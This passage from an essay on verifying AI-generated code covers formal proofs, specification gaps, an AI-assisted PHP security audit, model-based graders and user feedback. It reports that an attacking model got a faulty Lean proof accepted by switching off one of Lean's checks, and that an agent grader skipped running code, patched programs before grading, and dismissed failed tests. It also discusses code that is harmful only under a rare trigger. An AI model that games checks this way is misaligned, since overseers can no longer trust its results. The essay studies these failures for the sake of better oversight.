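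PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying fault since 2024. They had not found a way to exploit it, did not treat it as urgent, and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. At the PHP Foundation's request, the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and within two weeks one of its researchers had identified an exploitable flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz later found another exploitable flaw independently. This supports Christiano's view that a working attack can settle an argument that reading the code had left open.

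Repairing the flaw could not rule out similar ones. The PHP project soon announced a related flaw that occurs only with an unusual combination of settings and application code, and it left the fix for its next regular release.

The case has limits. People wrote PHP, so it provides no direct evidence about code from models trained on tests. A person also chose where the AI should look, according to a security consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). And the damage was smaller than many had feared. By mid-November there were reports of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because attacking a live server is harder than demonstrating an attack.

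The hardest case is code that a person or a training process has made harmful only under a rare condition. If a program deletes its records only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a billion random tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of catching it.

### How a proof covers every list

Formal proof is the strongest reply to these problems, because it can establish a claim about every input without trying them. Take a program that sorts a list by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest in the same way, and then inserting the first number just before the first element that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof that its output is always in order has four steps:

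1. An empty list is in order.
2. Inserting a number into an ordered list in this way keeps the list in order, because everything before the number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large.
3. So if the program puts every list of n numbers in order, it also does so for every list of n + 1 numbers.
4. It works for lists of length 0, hence for length 1, hence for length 2, and so on for every length.

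A proof checker such as Lean can mechanically confirm each step of a proof, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. This is attractive for overseeing a superhuman coding system because the overseers need to understand only the statement that the checker confirmed, not the program or the proof.

That specification can omit requirements, just as a test suite can. The proof above establishes only that the output is in order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets the same specification and has a shorter proof.

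The specification has to say both that the output is in order and that each number appears in it exactly as many times as in the input. Together, these requirements determine the right answer for every list of numbers. Some obvious alternatives to the second requirement fail. If the output must only be in order and as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values as the input, a program can turn (5, 1, 5) into (1, 1, 5), which loses one of the fives.

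This specification may still not be enough for the hospital. Suppose the booking system sorts appointments by time and two patients have appointments at nine o'clock. The specification allows either order, but the receptionist expects whoever booked first to be listed first. A developer who rewarded a model for verified programs would give full marks to both versions and, under the weaker specifications, to a program that returns an empty list. These false acceptances would happen every time, and repeated errors of this kind do the most damage in training.

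Ordinary tests can help by checking the specification itself. If the specification accepts an empty list as the output for the input (5, 1, 4), it is missing a requirement. A test will reveal this only if someone thinks to try that wrong output.

### Proofs in practice

Until recently, few projects attempted the proof because writing it took so much expert labour. Models can now write many of these proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) presents a collection of 12,504 formal specifications and reports how often models could write a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and on 27% in Lean.

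Those rates are more than a year old and probably far too low for current models, which have since produced Lean proofs of research results such as OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication. The benchmark also supplied the specifications, but someone has to write them for a new booking system. Wentworth objected that this can take as much work as writing the code.

Verified systems can also fail outside the part the proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that each run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None were in the communication protocols, which the proofs mainly covered. Most arose where the verified code met ordinary code, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the ordinary code.

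This result supports the use of proof, but it is also a reason for caution about the parts of a system that the proof doesn't cover. Tests work well where the verified program meets those parts, since a tester can run it with a real network and a real disk and see whether the proof's assumptions hold.

The checker needs protection too. In one command-line task from Rajan's audit, an attacking model that had read the verifier got a Lean proof accepted by switching off one of Lean's checks. Rajan supplied a corrected grader that rejects the proof. The weakness was in how the task used Lean, not in the logic. Similarly, the faulty GPU benchmarks had a sound reference program but an unsound comparison.

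Proof is most useful for requirements that are the same for every program. For example, software should never use memory that it has already released, and developers don't need to ask the hospital to know that. One statement of this rule covers every input, and the Rust compiler enforces it automatically for most code. A proof that PHP obeyed the rule would have ruled out the flaw involving stale information.

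In a hospital records system, the rule for who may read which records depends on the hospital. Unlike tests, a proof can show that the system enforces this rule on every input, but not that the hospital would still want the rule after considering a nurse who covers for a colleague on another ward. A proof also cannot show that code is easy to change, because no proof checker has a definition of that property.

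### Graders that use the product

Some requirements become visible only when someone uses the program. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge, built by the Qwen Team, that checks web pages roughly as a human inspector would. One model reads the request and the page, draws up a checklist and plans a series of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Software carries out the plan in a real browser and records what happens. Another model then uses the recording and the code to score the page against the checklist.

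A grader like this can detect a menu that does not open or an animation that breaks, even if no one has written a test for that page. The team used it to pick the best of four attempts at each task and trained a Qwen model on the selected attempts. The model's score on a benchmark judged by people rose from 78 to 84.

But the result depends on judging what belongs on the checklist and whether the page satisfies it. An earlier grader from the same team, which judged pages from only their code and screenshots, ranked eight models in much the same order as human reviewers did, but agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. Ties probably explain part of the disagreement, since guessing between two outcomes would agree about half the time. Still, training compares individual attempts, so a grader that is right only on average gives a much noisier reward than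 its ranking of models suggests.

The team had cruder problems when it used an agent to grade whole software projects. The agent sometimes read the code without running it, repaired the program before grading it, or dismissed a failed test because it judged the program's behaviour acceptable. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Adding still more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

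### Learning from users' replies

Users know more than any grader about what they want, and seeing a result teaches them more about it. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of its company's senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. Engineers rarely score an answer, so the team had a model judge whether each reply expressed approval or dissatisfaction. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral.

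Mistakes in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of the negative replies, and misunderstandings for 21.1%. These figures do not show how often the engineers discovered a new requirement when they saw the result, because the team's method counts a user who accepts an answer and immediately asks for something more as mildly approving. This is a reasonable verdict on the assistant, which did what the user had asked, but it does not identify the cases in which the user realised that the request was incomplete.

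The replies were still useful for training. The team made responses that had drawn approval more likely and those that had drawn complaints less likely, then compared the result with a model that only learned to imitate all the records. Success rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. On failed tasks, an AI judge found that the model also wasted less effort and explained the problem more clearly.

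The gains on SWE-bench show that a model can learn from users' reactions to write code that passes tests. They are weaker evidence that the model now meets requirements that tests leave out, because SWE-bench does not measure those requirements.

*The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers, which seems right for anything they can see. But users can complain only about faults they notice, and a security hole may never prompt a dissatisfied reply. Using their feedback also relies on a model's judgement, because the labelling model has to decide what a curt reply means and whether a complaint is fair. Finally, feedback arrives after the program has done its work, which is acceptable for a badly placed button but too late for a missed cancer appointment.
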